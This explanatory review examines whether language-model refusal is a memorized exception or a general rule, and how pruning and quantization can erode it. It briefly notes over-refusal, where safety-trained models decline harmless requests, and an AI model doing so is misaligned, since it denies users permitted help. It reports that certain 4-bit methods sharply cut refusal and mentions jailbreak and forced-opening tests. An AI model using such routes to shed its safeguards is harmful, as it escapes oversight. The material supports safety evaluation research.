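# Are Refusal and Other Safety Behaviors Memorized Exceptions or General Rules?

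## What would make refusal a memorized exception?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. It learns grammar, facts and many skills this way, but it will also continue almost anything, including a request for a poison recipe. In later safety training, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset. They use harmful requests paired with responses that decline them, or they reward the model for declining. This teaches the model refusal, which means declining a request because it counts as harmful. Safety training for some newer models is less blunt. OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse, but gave GPT-5 Thinking what *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls safe-completion training,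 which focuses on whether the output is safe.

Pretraining uses far more data than fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training recipe for a family of open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The first round of fine-tuning for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used about 2.27 million examples, and roughly 90,000 of those (4%) took their prompts from safety datasets. A network might store a behavior it learns so late, and from so little data, as a list of special cases.

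That possibility matters because developers often compress models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets some of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to zero. Quantization keeps the weights but stores them with fewer bits, for instance 8 instead of 32. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compressed image classifiers and found that overall accuracy hardly changed, but the damage was concentrated in the long tail, the many kinds of case that each appear only rarely in the training data. Harmful requests have a long tail too, since requests for a ship's forged cargo papers, for example, are far rarer than requests about bombs or malware. If refusals fall in the long tail, compression could remove them while the model still writes good prose.

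### Rules, exceptions and a score

*Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses English past tenses to illustrate the difference between a rule and an exception. *Kiss* becomes *kissed* by a general rule, so a learner who has never met the verb *bink* can still produce *binked*. The learner has to memorize that *go* becomes *went*, because practice on other verbs doesn't help. Small families such as *sing–sang* and *ring–rang* fall in between. To place a case on this scale, Jiang and colleagues hold it out, train on larger and larger samples of the remaining data, and measure how much data the model needs to get it right. The model gets cases under a strong rule right even from small samples, but it often gets exceptions wrong even after training on nearly all the data. Refusal could fall anywhere on this scale,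 and different refusals could fall in different places.

Memorization, in the sense that matters here, is getting a training example right only because that example was in the training data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure it with a score that Feldman had introduced a year earlier. For example *i* in a training set:

memorization(*i*) = P(model gets *i* right, trained with *i*) − P(model gets *i* right, trained without *i*)

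The probabilities are taken over random variation in training, such as the network's starting weights. Suppose a safety dataset contains one request for forged cargo papers, paired with a refusal. A developer trains many models on the full dataset, and 90% refuse that request. When the developer trains many more without the example, 20% refuse. The score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so most of the models that refuse do so because of that one example. Suppose the same dataset also contains several hundred requests for bomb instructions. Perhaps 98% of models refuse a particular one when it is in the training data and 97% when it is removed, for a score of 0.01. Models trained without that example refuse almost as often because they learned to from other examples, much as a speaker who has never heard *kissed* can form it by following the pattern of other verbs.

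Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when its score exceeds a fixed level such as 0.5. Feldman and Zhang used 0.25 as the threshold for significant memorization, and the high-scoring pictures in their image datasets were mostly odd, ambiguous or mislabeled. A score near zero can also mean that the model failed to learn the example. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applied the score to text and found low values for the hardest documents, because even models trained on those documents could not predict them. A low score therefore points to a rule only when the model also gets the example right.

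Averaged over a training set, the score almost exactly equals the gap between accuracy on the training examples and accuracy on fresh examples from the same source. If a model refused 99% of the harmful requests in its safety data but only 60% of new ones drawn the same way, the average score on those requests would be about 0.39. Measuring individual scores takes far more compute, and nobody is going to do it the way Zhang and colleagues did with a frontier model. For each dataset, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of the documents, and compared the models that had seen a given document with those that had not.

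### Why good learners might need to memorize

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the most accurate learner has to store exceptions when the data is long-tailed.

His argument treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species in foliage or requests for one kind of forgery. In a sample of *n* examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. If the learner cannot infer the label of such a singleton from the rest of the data, it can only memorize the label or get it wrong. Memorizing helps if the subpopulation has a true frequency of around 1/*n*, because more of its members will appear later. It helps very little if the example is an outlier. The learner cannot tell these cases apart from a single example, so it does best to memorize both.

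Feldman turned this into a bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once in the sample. It is negligible unless the distribution of frequencies has a long tail. Feldman's example has 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 samples and frequencies that follow Zipf's law, so the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the samples are then singletons, and each one that the learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/*n* to its error. With ten equally common labels, a learner that does not memorize has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15%.

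In the theory, compression is one of several things that limit how much a model can memorize, and this limit lowers accuracy more for small groups. Feldman caps the memorization score at 0.5 and compares two groups with 5,000 subpopulations each. The group with 50,000 examples loses about 1.5 points of accuracy, and the group with 10,000 loses about 3.5. If safety data is like the smaller group, the theory seems to predict that compression would hurt refusal more than behaviors with more training data.

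It is less clear how far the theory applies outside its own assumptions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a later information-theoretic argument that reaches the same conclusion, but expresses doubt that such constructed settings carry over to typical datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to apply the theory to language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by suggesting that memorized rare examples can help a model generalize to new combinations of familiar parts.

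For refusal, the argument's weak point is its assumption that the rest of the data don't determine a singleton's label. That holds for the past tenses of irregular verbs, but it may well not hold for harmful requests, because they all call for much the same response. Pretraining has already taught the model a great deal about forgery and fraud, so a few hundred refusals of common frauds might be enough to determine the right response to a rare one. In that case the long tail would still exist, but, as Feldman's own account allows, the model would not need to memorize labels that other examples already determine.

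### Four claims that come apart

The argument that refusal will break because safety data are rare combines four claims, each of which can be true without the others: safety data are rare, the model memorizes individual safety examples, the response it learns is narrow, and the network stores the behavior in a fragile way.

How rare safety examples are in a training mix depends on how much other data it contains. According to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), the fine-tuning mixture of Tülu 3, an earlier open recipe, has over 100,000 safety examples among some 939,000, which is more than a tenth. Olmo 3 reuses Tülu 3's safety prompts, but their share fell to 4%, largely because its developers added so much mathematics and code. Developers can also move safety material to an earlier stage of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes putting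 synthetic alignment data straight into the pretraining mix. Rarity also doesn't determine how broadly a model applies what it learns. The experiments in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used as few as 256 safety examples, and models trained on explicit refusal statements went on to refuse harmless requests as well. Such over-refusal usually happens because a request resembles a harmful one, so it looks much more like an over-applied rule, as when children say *goed*, than a set of memorized cases.

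Confusingly, many researchers also call a text memorized if the model can recite it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), for example, counts a sequence as memorized when the model, given its first 32 tokens, produces the next 32 exactly. A text can meet this definition and still have a low memorization score. Zhang and colleagues found that templated texts with many near-copies, such as routine notices about stock options, score close to zero, since deleting one copy changes little. A stock apology like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" should also score low, because a model may learn to recite it from thousands of examples without depending on any one of them. Models can even recite text that never appeared in that exact form in their training data. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers removed every verbatim occurrence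 of 1,000 sequences from the training data, and the retrained model still completed a significant fraction of them.

A model can also store training examples and still have general skills. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted the open model OLMo 2 with only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it produced near-copies of its own fine-tuning examples. The same model follows instructions that were not in its training data. So finding a safety example stored in a model would not show that the model refuses by looking it up.

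In some experiments, what models memorize generalizes poorly. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted benchmark questions into pretraining data at controlled rates. The models learned the answers, sometimes after a single exposure, but with small exceptions they did not improve on unseen questions from the same benchmarks. On one benchmark, when the question format changed, they did worse on the memorized questions than on new ones. If refusal were a memorized exception, it would similarly work on the wording in the safety data but fail when that wording changed slightly.

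A safety behavior can apply broadly and still be easy to break. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety behavior, but this fragility tells us very little about how broadly the behavior applies while it is intact.

### A broad rule about the wrong thing

Besides a rule about harm or a list of cases, a model could learn a broad rule based on surface cues, such as certain words, a certain tone, or a general resemblance to the harmful requests in the safety data. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) cites a distinction between memorizing examples and "heuristic memorization", or shortcut learning. A model with such a shortcut would refuse requests it had never seen, and no single example would matter much, but it would be responding to the cues rather than to harm.

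Two experiments outside ordinary chatbot refusal show how this can happen. For *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers fine-tuned image-generating models to refuse prompts that mention feet. The models refused most of these and drew safe subjects without complaint. When a prompt used "secondary balance units", a rare expression for the same thing, all but one of the models never refused. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model learned to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, with an explicit instruction to do so in half of its training prompts. Once the test prompts left out the instruction, its accuracy on such questions fell to zero. (That is admitting ignorance, a different thing from refusing harm, but the dependence on a cue is the same.)

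Some researchers think safety training almost inevitably teaches models to rely on surface cues. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) describes refusal training as relying on specific textual patterns. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes further in the case of AI agents that act for a user. It argues that whether an action is safe depends on what the user intends and has authorized, so if the input contains neither, training on inputs and outputs can pick up only surface features that correlate with safety. This argument applies to refusal only when the harm in a request depends on facts outside the text. It doesn't apply to a request for nerve gas, for example, because the text alone shows the harm.

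### What each view predicts

| Test | If refusals are memorized exceptions | If refusal is a general rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Refusals go early, while general ability is still intact | Refusal lasts about as long as other broad abilities |
| Removing one safety example | The model stops refusing that request and its near relatives | Almost nothing changes |
| Number of examples of one kind of harm | Refusal of that kind rises and falls with the count | Refusal levels off after a modest number of examples of any kind |
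| Unfamiliar requests | The model answers them | The model refuses them if they are harmful |

The pattern in which a model loses refusals under compression is better evidence of whether they are memorized exceptions than early loss alone, because a general rule can also be stored in a fragile way. Exceptions should disappear piecemeal, the rarest first, while a damaged rule should weaken across all kinds of request at once. This test is complicated by the margin, which is how strongly a model favors its chosen output over the alternative. If a model only slightly favors refusing over answering, slight damage will flip the refusal whether it was memorized or follows from a rule.

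Removing examples is the most direct test because it measures the memorization score itself, though at full scale researchers have to use approximations such as influence functions. Duplicates can make the score misleading. If a dataset holds ten near-copies of one request and a researcher deletes one, the model still learns the response from the other nine, so the score is low even if the model hasn't learned a general rule.

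*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) lists repetition among the clearest predictors that a model will reproduce a text. Wei and colleagues add that the number of repetitions matters relative to the size of the corpus, and that models retain material from late in training better than material from early on. Safety data is a tiny share of all training data, which would make it harder to memorize, but it comes near the end of training, which would make it easier to retain. A general rule should depend much less on either factor. The difference should be clearest for a kind of harm with no training examples, where a look-up table has no entry.

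Unfamiliar requests have to be chosen carefully, because Feldman's theory assumes that a stored example also helps with its close neighbors. Refusing a light paraphrase of a training request is therefore weak evidence for a rule, while refusing a kind of harm absent from the safety data is much stronger evidence. Of the four tests, only the one using unfamiliar requests can distinguish a rule about surface cues from a rule about harm, since both should give the same results in the other three. Distinguishing them requires harmless requests worded like harmful ones, and harmful requests that sound innocent.

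## What do neural networks lose first when they are compressed?

Losing memorized examples only matters if a network relies on them for new cases. Feldman's theory implies that it does, since storing one rare example helps with similar cases later. To check this on real images, Feldman and Zhang measured influence, which is how much a model's behavior would change without one particular training example:

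influence(*i* on *j*) = P(model gets test image *j* right, trained with *i*) − P(model gets *j* right, trained without *i*)

An image's memorization score is the same quantity, with that image as both the training image and the test image. Leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so the researchers instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each network saw a random 70% of the training images. Zhang and colleagues later also trained many networks on random subsets, using text.

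Memorization was common and useful. About 32% of the training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or higher. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized images therefore helped accuracy more than average, even though they included the mislabeled ones.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image of the same class, where networks classified the test image correctly at least 15 percentage points more often if they had trained on the memorized image. They found 1,641 pairs, which included 1,462 different test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect this large. The two images in most pairs look alike.

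Memorization played a much smaller part on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where the images vary little and each class has many examples. On datasets where memorization mattered more, it happened before the last layer. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, using features from a network trained on all the data, their method completely failed to detect the memorized examples. A memorized example therefore helps shape the features that the network uses for everything else, rather than being stored as a separate entry at the output that compression could remove or leave intact.

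### The images that pruned networks get wrong

Hooker and colleagues looked at compression directly. They trained 30 networks from scratch for each level of pruning, and 30 without pruning, so that they could separate the effect of compression from the luck of one training run. For each test image they took the label that the 30 unpruned networks predicted most often and the label that the 30 pruned networks predicted most often. If the two differ, the image is a pruning-identified exemplar, or PIE:

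PIE(*i*, *t*) = 1 if modal label(*i*, unpruned) ≠ modal label(*i*, fraction *t* pruned), and 0 otherwise

The correct label plays no part in the definition, so an image can also qualify because pruning made the networks right. Separately, they counted the classes whose accuracy moved significantly more or less than overall accuracy did, using a statistical test with a 5% threshold. These are the ImageNet results:

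| Compression | Accuracy | Classes that shifted significantly | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

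At 90% pruning, overall accuracy drops by only about four points, but 637 of the 1,000 classes shift relative to the average, and about a tenth of the test images are pruning-identified exemplars (PIEs), images that the pruned and unpruned models typically classify differently. Some classes gain relative to the average, but the losses are much larger than the gains, so a small group of classes accounts for most of the lost accuracy.

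Quantization did less harm than pruning. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 32 keeps a quarter of the original storage, so 70% pruning is a fairer comparison than 90%. Even at 70%, pruning shifted 372 classes, while 8-bit quantization shifted 119 or 144. The smallest effects in the table may be due to chance. With a 5% threshold, around 50 of 1,000 classes would pass without any real effect, so the 58 under 16-bit storage are probably noise. The 16-bit networks lost almost no accuracy, yet they produced more PIEs than 30% pruning did. Many PIEs are probably images with nearly tied labels, where the most common label would change between any two batches of 30 networks.

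That fits how people judged the images. Hooker and colleagues showed 1,230 images to 85 participants without telling them which were PIEs. The participants judged that 44% of the PIEs required a fine-grained distinction, such as rock crab versus fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the other images. They saw several objects in 59% of the PIEs and 40% of the others. They judged the label wrong, or the image too uninformative to support it, for 20% of the PIEs and 9% of the others. About 14% of the images in each group had blur or similar corruption. Unpruned networks also classified PIEs less accurately, getting about 40% right, compared with 77% across the whole test set.

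This evidence doesn't show that the damaged images are rare, although Hooker and colleagues conclude that they belong to the long tail. Their human study measured ambiguity and difficulty, not frequency, and ImageNet's classes are all roughly similar in size. A photograph of a canoe with a paddle in it isn't rare, but compression can easily change its label because two labels are defensible and the network has to pick one. Refusal could work the same way. Compression might change the response to a borderline question about lock-picking however many similar questions the safety data contains, yet preserve the refusal of a blatant request for forged cargo papers even though such requests are rare.

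### When the classes really are rare

Medical images allow a better test of rarity, because some diseases have hundreds of times more training images than others. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of chest X-rays and one of skin photographs. In the chest X-rays, the most common of 20 classes ("no finding") has 44,625 training images and the rarest, air trapped in the middle of the chest, has 88. The skin photographs cover eight kinds of lesion, with between 203 and 10,944 images of each. The researchers kept this imbalance instead of showing the rare classes more often.

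They pruned two kinds of network by four methods, removing weights in steps of 5% up to 95%, and repeated everything with three random seeds. For each class, they recorded how much pruning it took for average precision to fall by a fifth. Average precision reflects both how many of the true cases a network finds and how many of the cases it flags are correct. Rarer classes tended to reach that point with less pruning under all four methods, though the relationship was stronger for some methods than others. At 95% pruning, rarer classes had also generally lost more average precision.

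Only two of the four methods tested forgetting. They removed either the smallest weights or random weights from a trained network without retraining it, which is close to what happens when someone compresses a released chat model. The other two, SNIP and GraSP, chose which weights to remove before training on the medical images began. They therefore tested how well a network with less capacity learns rare diseases, which is the situation Feldman's theory describes.

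This is the clearest evidence here that rarity and fragility are correlated. But it is about whole classes, and even the rarest has 88 examples. A network could have learned a general but weak pattern from those 88, and pruning would damage that pattern early too. Rare diseases may also be harder to see. The correlation therefore doesn't show that pruned networks lose memorized cases in particular.

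### Removing memorized text from a language model

Memorized material is easier to isolate in a language model if we define it as text the model can recite. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) searched for the weights responsible for reciting it and removed them.

Merullo and colleagues' method uses the curvature of the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. At the end of training, a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. Earlier work had linked memorized examples to steep directions. They point out that each memorized example has its own steep direction, which is flat for nearly all other text. These directions look flat when curvature is averaged over a large body of text, while directions that the model uses for many different texts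 keep a moderate curvature throughout.

To estimate that average, they ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the open model OLMo 2, in its 7-billion-parameter version. For each weight matrix *W* in the model's feed-forward layers, they recorded two tables of averages. *A* describes which patterns in the inputs to *W* occur together, and *G* does the same for the gradients at its output, meaning the directions in which a change in output would affect the loss. If *v*ⱼ is one of the main input patterns in *A*, with strength μⱼ, and *u*ᵢ is one of the main output patterns in *G*, with strength λᵢ, then

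*W* = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*W v*ⱼ and the curvature of component (*i*, *j*) ≈ λᵢμⱼ

A component gets a high value if its input pattern turns up often and the loss is often sensitive to its output. The edit keeps the highest-valued components, in order, until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and sets the rest to zero. In effect, it prunes patterns of weights instead of single weights.

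The ranking separated memorized passages from other text. In one late layer, the flattest half of the input patterns responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages, and the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text. Removing the flat components suppressed recitation of memorized passages, including ones the researchers had not singled out. It worked much better on those passages than an existing method that needs examples of what to remove, and it did less damage to the prediction of ordinary text.

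The edit also made the model worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic. It could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Its logical reasoning mostly stayed intact, and in some cases improved. Performance fell more on tasks whose data more strongly activated the removed components.

Arithmetic is common, and models mostly do it without having memorized the sums. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it relies on specialized directions in the weights whether or not the model has memorized the individual problems. This matters for refusal because ordinary training text contains few harmful requests followed by refusals, so a mechanism that handles every harmful request by one rule could still look flat on average. An edit like this one might then remove the rule along with the recited licenses and song lyrics, even though it was general.

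### From a weight error to a flipped decision

A decision with a small margin is easy to flip whether or not the model memorized it, and a short derivation shows how easy. Suppose a model refuses a request because "I'm sorry" scores higher than "Sure" as a way to begin. The margin *m* is the difference between the two scores. Compression replaces each weight *w*ⱼ with *w*ⱼ + Δⱼ. If *g*ⱼ is the rate at which the margin changes with that weight, and the errors are small, then

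new margin ≈ *m* + Σ *g*ⱼΔⱼ

The sum is the dot product of the margin's gradient and the weight error. The decision flips if the sum is less than −*m*.

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid with spacing δ. The rounding errors lie between −δ/2 and δ/2, and if they spread evenly over that range, each has a variance of δ²/12. If they are also independent, the shift in the margin averages zero and has a standard deviation of

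σ = δ × √(Σ *g*ⱼ²) / √12

A sum of many small independent errors roughly follows a bell curve, so

P(flip) = Φ(−*m*/σ)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A decision with a margin of 2σ, or two noise units, flips about 2% of the time. With a margin of half a unit, it flips about 31% of the time. A tie is a coin toss.

Each bit that a quantizer drops doubles the grid spacing and therefore σ. A margin of four noise units gives a flip rate of about 0.003%. With one bit fewer, the same margin equals two noise units and the rate is 2%. With two bits fewer, it equals one unit and the rate is 16%. A behavior can therefore seem unaffected through several steps of compression and then fail quickly, even if the network stores it the same way as other behaviors.

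The approximation suits pruning less well. A pruned weight has an error of −*w*ⱼ, which may not be small, and the errors are not random, because the pruning method chooses which weights to remove. SNIP, for example, removes weights for which the product of the weight and the gradient of the training loss is small. In the medical study, SNIP's networks declined the most gradually, although they had also trained after pruning. The approximation is also no use when extreme quantization makes the computation itself collapse. Zhou, Cao and colleagues found in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* that this can happen at 2 bits, whereas 4-bit models keep their patterns of computation while errors accumulate.

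### Do rarely reinforced behaviors have small margins?

The derivation does not mention training data, but Ferrara (2026) links the two in *QuantiBias*, a benchmark of stereotyping in compressed models. He argues that compression first degrades the behaviors that training reinforces least often. If he is right, this provides a mechanism for the long-tail account of refusal.

Ferrara assumes in his proof that each behavior has its own direction in the weights, at right angles to all the others. A behavior's margin grows with the weights' component along its direction, and the typical size of that component grows with how often training reinforced the behavior. He also assumes that the quantizer distributes a limited number of bits optimally, which means it gives none to directions whose signal falls below a threshold. The threshold rises as the number of available bits falls, so behaviors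 are lost in order, starting with the rarest.

Ferrara concedes that real quantizers are not optimal in this sense and do not simply erase weak directions. He argues that the ordering still holds, because rounding on a fixed grid adds the same amount of error in every direction, and that error is a larger fraction of a weak signal than of a strong one.

The link between frequency and strength is harder to defend. Ferrara argues that every training step that reinforces a behavior adds to the weights along that behavior's direction, so more steps build a larger component. But once a model gets an example confidently right, the gradient from further examples like it is close to zero, so the thousandth refusal of a bomb request adds far less than the tenth. Developers can also strengthen refusal without adding examples, by training for longer on a small dataset or rewarding refusal more heavily.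 And behaviors share weights. If refusing forgers and refusing bomb-makers use the same direction, each example of one reinforces the other, and the number of examples of each kind stops mattering.

Ferrara counts refusal among the behaviors that withstand compression. He argues that refusal of overtly harmful requests has a wide margin because safety training reinforces it directly, and in his tests it held steady down to about one bit per weight. His example of a rarely reinforced behavior is not volunteering a stereotype in an open-ended answer, which he says was never a direct training target. "Rare" here therefore cannot mean a small share of the training data, because refusal would then be rare too.

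Ferrara argues separately that a behavior is fragile when it is missing from the text sample used to guide compression, however common it was in training. Many modern quantizers give more precision to weights where the loss is steeply curved, and they measure that curvature on a sample that is often code and chat. Merullo and colleagues' edit is like an extreme version of this, with zero precision below the cutoff. Ferrara proves, for a simplified quantizer, that the noise in a behavior's margin must be large if the sample barely exercises the weights behind that behavior. If his argument is right, adding some harmful requests and refusals to the sample might protect refusal. But Ferrara did not measure how well such samples cover bias. He infers poor coverage from the pattern of damage he wants to explain, which makes the reasoning somewhat circular.

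### How well margins predict real flips

The margin part of the argument has had several good tests. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers to guide its further training. They compressed eight reward models to 4 bits with various methods and compared the models' preferences before and after compression on 2,985 pairs of answers. The margin is the difference between the two scores in a pair, and σ is the standard deviation of its change under compression. They estimated σ on half the pairs and predicted flips in preference on the other half.

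Compression flipped between 1.1% and 12.3% of preferences. Accuracy often didn't reflect this. One model's accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%, although 119 of its preferences had flipped, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. In all 30 combinations of model and compression method, at least 89% of the flips had margins below two noise units. Larger models' preferences flipped less often because their margins were wider relative to the noise. In one family, a quarter of the smallest model's decisions had margins below two noise units, compared with 7% for a model about 13 times its size.

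The bell curve itself did less well, predicting too many flips in all 30 combinations, typically by 20–45%. It did better in *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), a study of language models that fill in many words of a text at once. The curve came within 0.1 percentage points of the observed flip rates on one model and 0.8 on another, but only after the researchers had fitted σ to the observed flips.

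Shewale and colleagues then tested three chat models that judge which of two answers is better. In two of six settings, the formula erred in the opposite direction, predicting too few flips. In the worst, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts would flip, and 37.6% did. Some verdicts flipped despite margins of three to five noise units, where the bell curve predicts almost no flips. High-confidence answers also flip in models that pick from a list of options, but much more rarely. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) found that most flips occurred on questions where the uncompressed model gave its top answer less than 70% probability. However, one 4-bit version also changed its answer on 11 of the 18,125 questions where the uncompressed model had been at least 90% confident.

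One reason may be that σ varies between inputs. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found that they tended to make large errors on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. If some inputs amplify rounding errors and others damp them, a single average σ will be too small for the first group, and confident decisions there will flip more often than the formula predicts. A weaker bound holds for any distribution of errors. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) starts from the fact that a flip requires an error at least as large as the margin. So for any threshold τ, the flip rate is at most the share of margins at or below τ plus the share of errors against the decision that are larger than τ.

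The errors may also lean in one direction. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose that quantization shrinks margins roughly linearly, according to Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*. A linear change has the form

new margin ≈ *c* × *m* + *b*

Shrinkage means that *c* is between 0 and 1. It can't flip a decision by itself, because a positive margin stays positive, but it leaves a smaller margin for noise to overcome. An offset *b* moves every margin by the same amount. For the earlier decision with a margin of two noise units, halving the margin through shrinkage or subtracting one unit through an offset raises the chance of a flip from 2% to 16%, so a formula that assumes zero-mean noise will predict too few flips. In a chat model, an offset toward answering would weaken refusal of every kind of request.

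Khan and Tiwari tested the proposal on a small model that chooses among named options. Compression shifted the model's margins by an offset and did not shrink them. A linear fit still predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.1 percentage points when they rounded the weights, but it missed by up to 9 points when they removed weights or whole layers. Margins may behave differently in the models that Wu and colleagues studied, but the result suggests that a margin rule developed for quantization should not be applied to pruning.

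None of these experiments measured how often training had reinforced the decisions that flipped, so they support the margin account but don't test Ferrara's link to rarity. Some of the results suggest that difficulty, rather than rarity, made the decisions flip. Shewale and colleagues saw the most flips, 12–13%, on pairs written to mislead a judge, and low single-digit percentages on easy chat. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) studied 50 quantized models and found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

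Khan and Tiwari's comparison of familiar and unfamiliar questions is the closest match to the case of a rare harmful request. Rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3% of their model's decisions on questions like those it had trained on and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks, where it was close to guessing. On the benchmark questions, the model scored its top two options almost equally, so a small error was enough to swap them. It had no memorized answers to those questions that rounding could have erased. If a compressed chat model stops refusing unusual harmful requests before common ones, that alone won't show that it had memorized its refusals, because a general rule that the model applies with less confidence to unfamiliar cases would fail in the same order.

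## Does compression remove refusal first?

If refusals are exceptions that a model has memorized, compression should remove them while the model can still do most other things. Researchers have compressed dozens of chat models and counted refusals before and after. Their results differ on how much compression reduces refusal. Some models refuse just as often after compression, and a few refuse more often.

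### Four bits can cost almost everything or nothing

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the most alarming losses of refusal. It compares six models in 51 combinations of model and number format, 45 of them compressed. In nine of those 45, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the text quality score fell by less than 2 points or rose, so a developer who checked only quality could have released all nine.

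Seven of the nine use AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods that store weights in 4 bits and use a sample of text to decide how to round them. The other two use formats from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers.

| Format | Compressed models | Refusal fell, quality held | Largest change in judged refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, 8-bit | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| llama.cpp, 6-bit | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
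| llama.cpp, 5-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| llama.cpp, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| llama.cpp, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| llama.cpp, 2-bit | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column is based on a language model's judgment of each reply. The worst loss under GPTQ was 51 points by that measure and 68 by the study's direct refusal score. All nine cases remained after a second judge model relabeled 11,470 items.

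The number of bits can't explain these losses. The 4-bit llama.cpp format never changed judged refusal by more than 3 points, while 4-bit AWQ changed it by up to 57. The effect also varies greatly by method within a single model. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, lost 62 points of refusal under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested the same model with NF4, another 4-bit format. The model refused 98.3% of 520 harmful requests at full precision, and NF4 lowered that by 0.4 points. Both studies drew their harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. If four bits were too few to preserve the model's refusals, NF4 should have removed them too.

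The steady quality scores don't establish that the models' general ability survived compression. They measure how closely text resembles a reference answer, and Llama 3.2 1B scored more than 8 points higher after AWQ or GPTQ, even though rounding its weights is unlikely to have improved the model. In these nine cases, refusal failed before text quality visibly did, which is a weaker result than the memorization account predicts.

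Compressed models that lost the most refusals also tended to use their stock refusal opening less often, to begin in more varied ways and to write longer refusal-like text. These changes look more like a general tendency weakening than a memorized exception being deleted, because deletion should leave an ordinary answer in place of the refusal.

### Reversing, shuffling and scaling the rounding error

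Rounding to 4 bits changes nearly every weight slightly, as adding random noise would. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether refusal depends on the size of the changes or on the particular errors from rounding.

The experiments tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters in two settings. In the forced-opening setting, the researcher supplied the first eight tokens of an agreeable reply to a harmful request and let the model continue, to test whether it could still refuse. In the other setting, the model wrote its own replies from the start to 400 jailbreak prompts, which frame or disguise a request to get around safety training.

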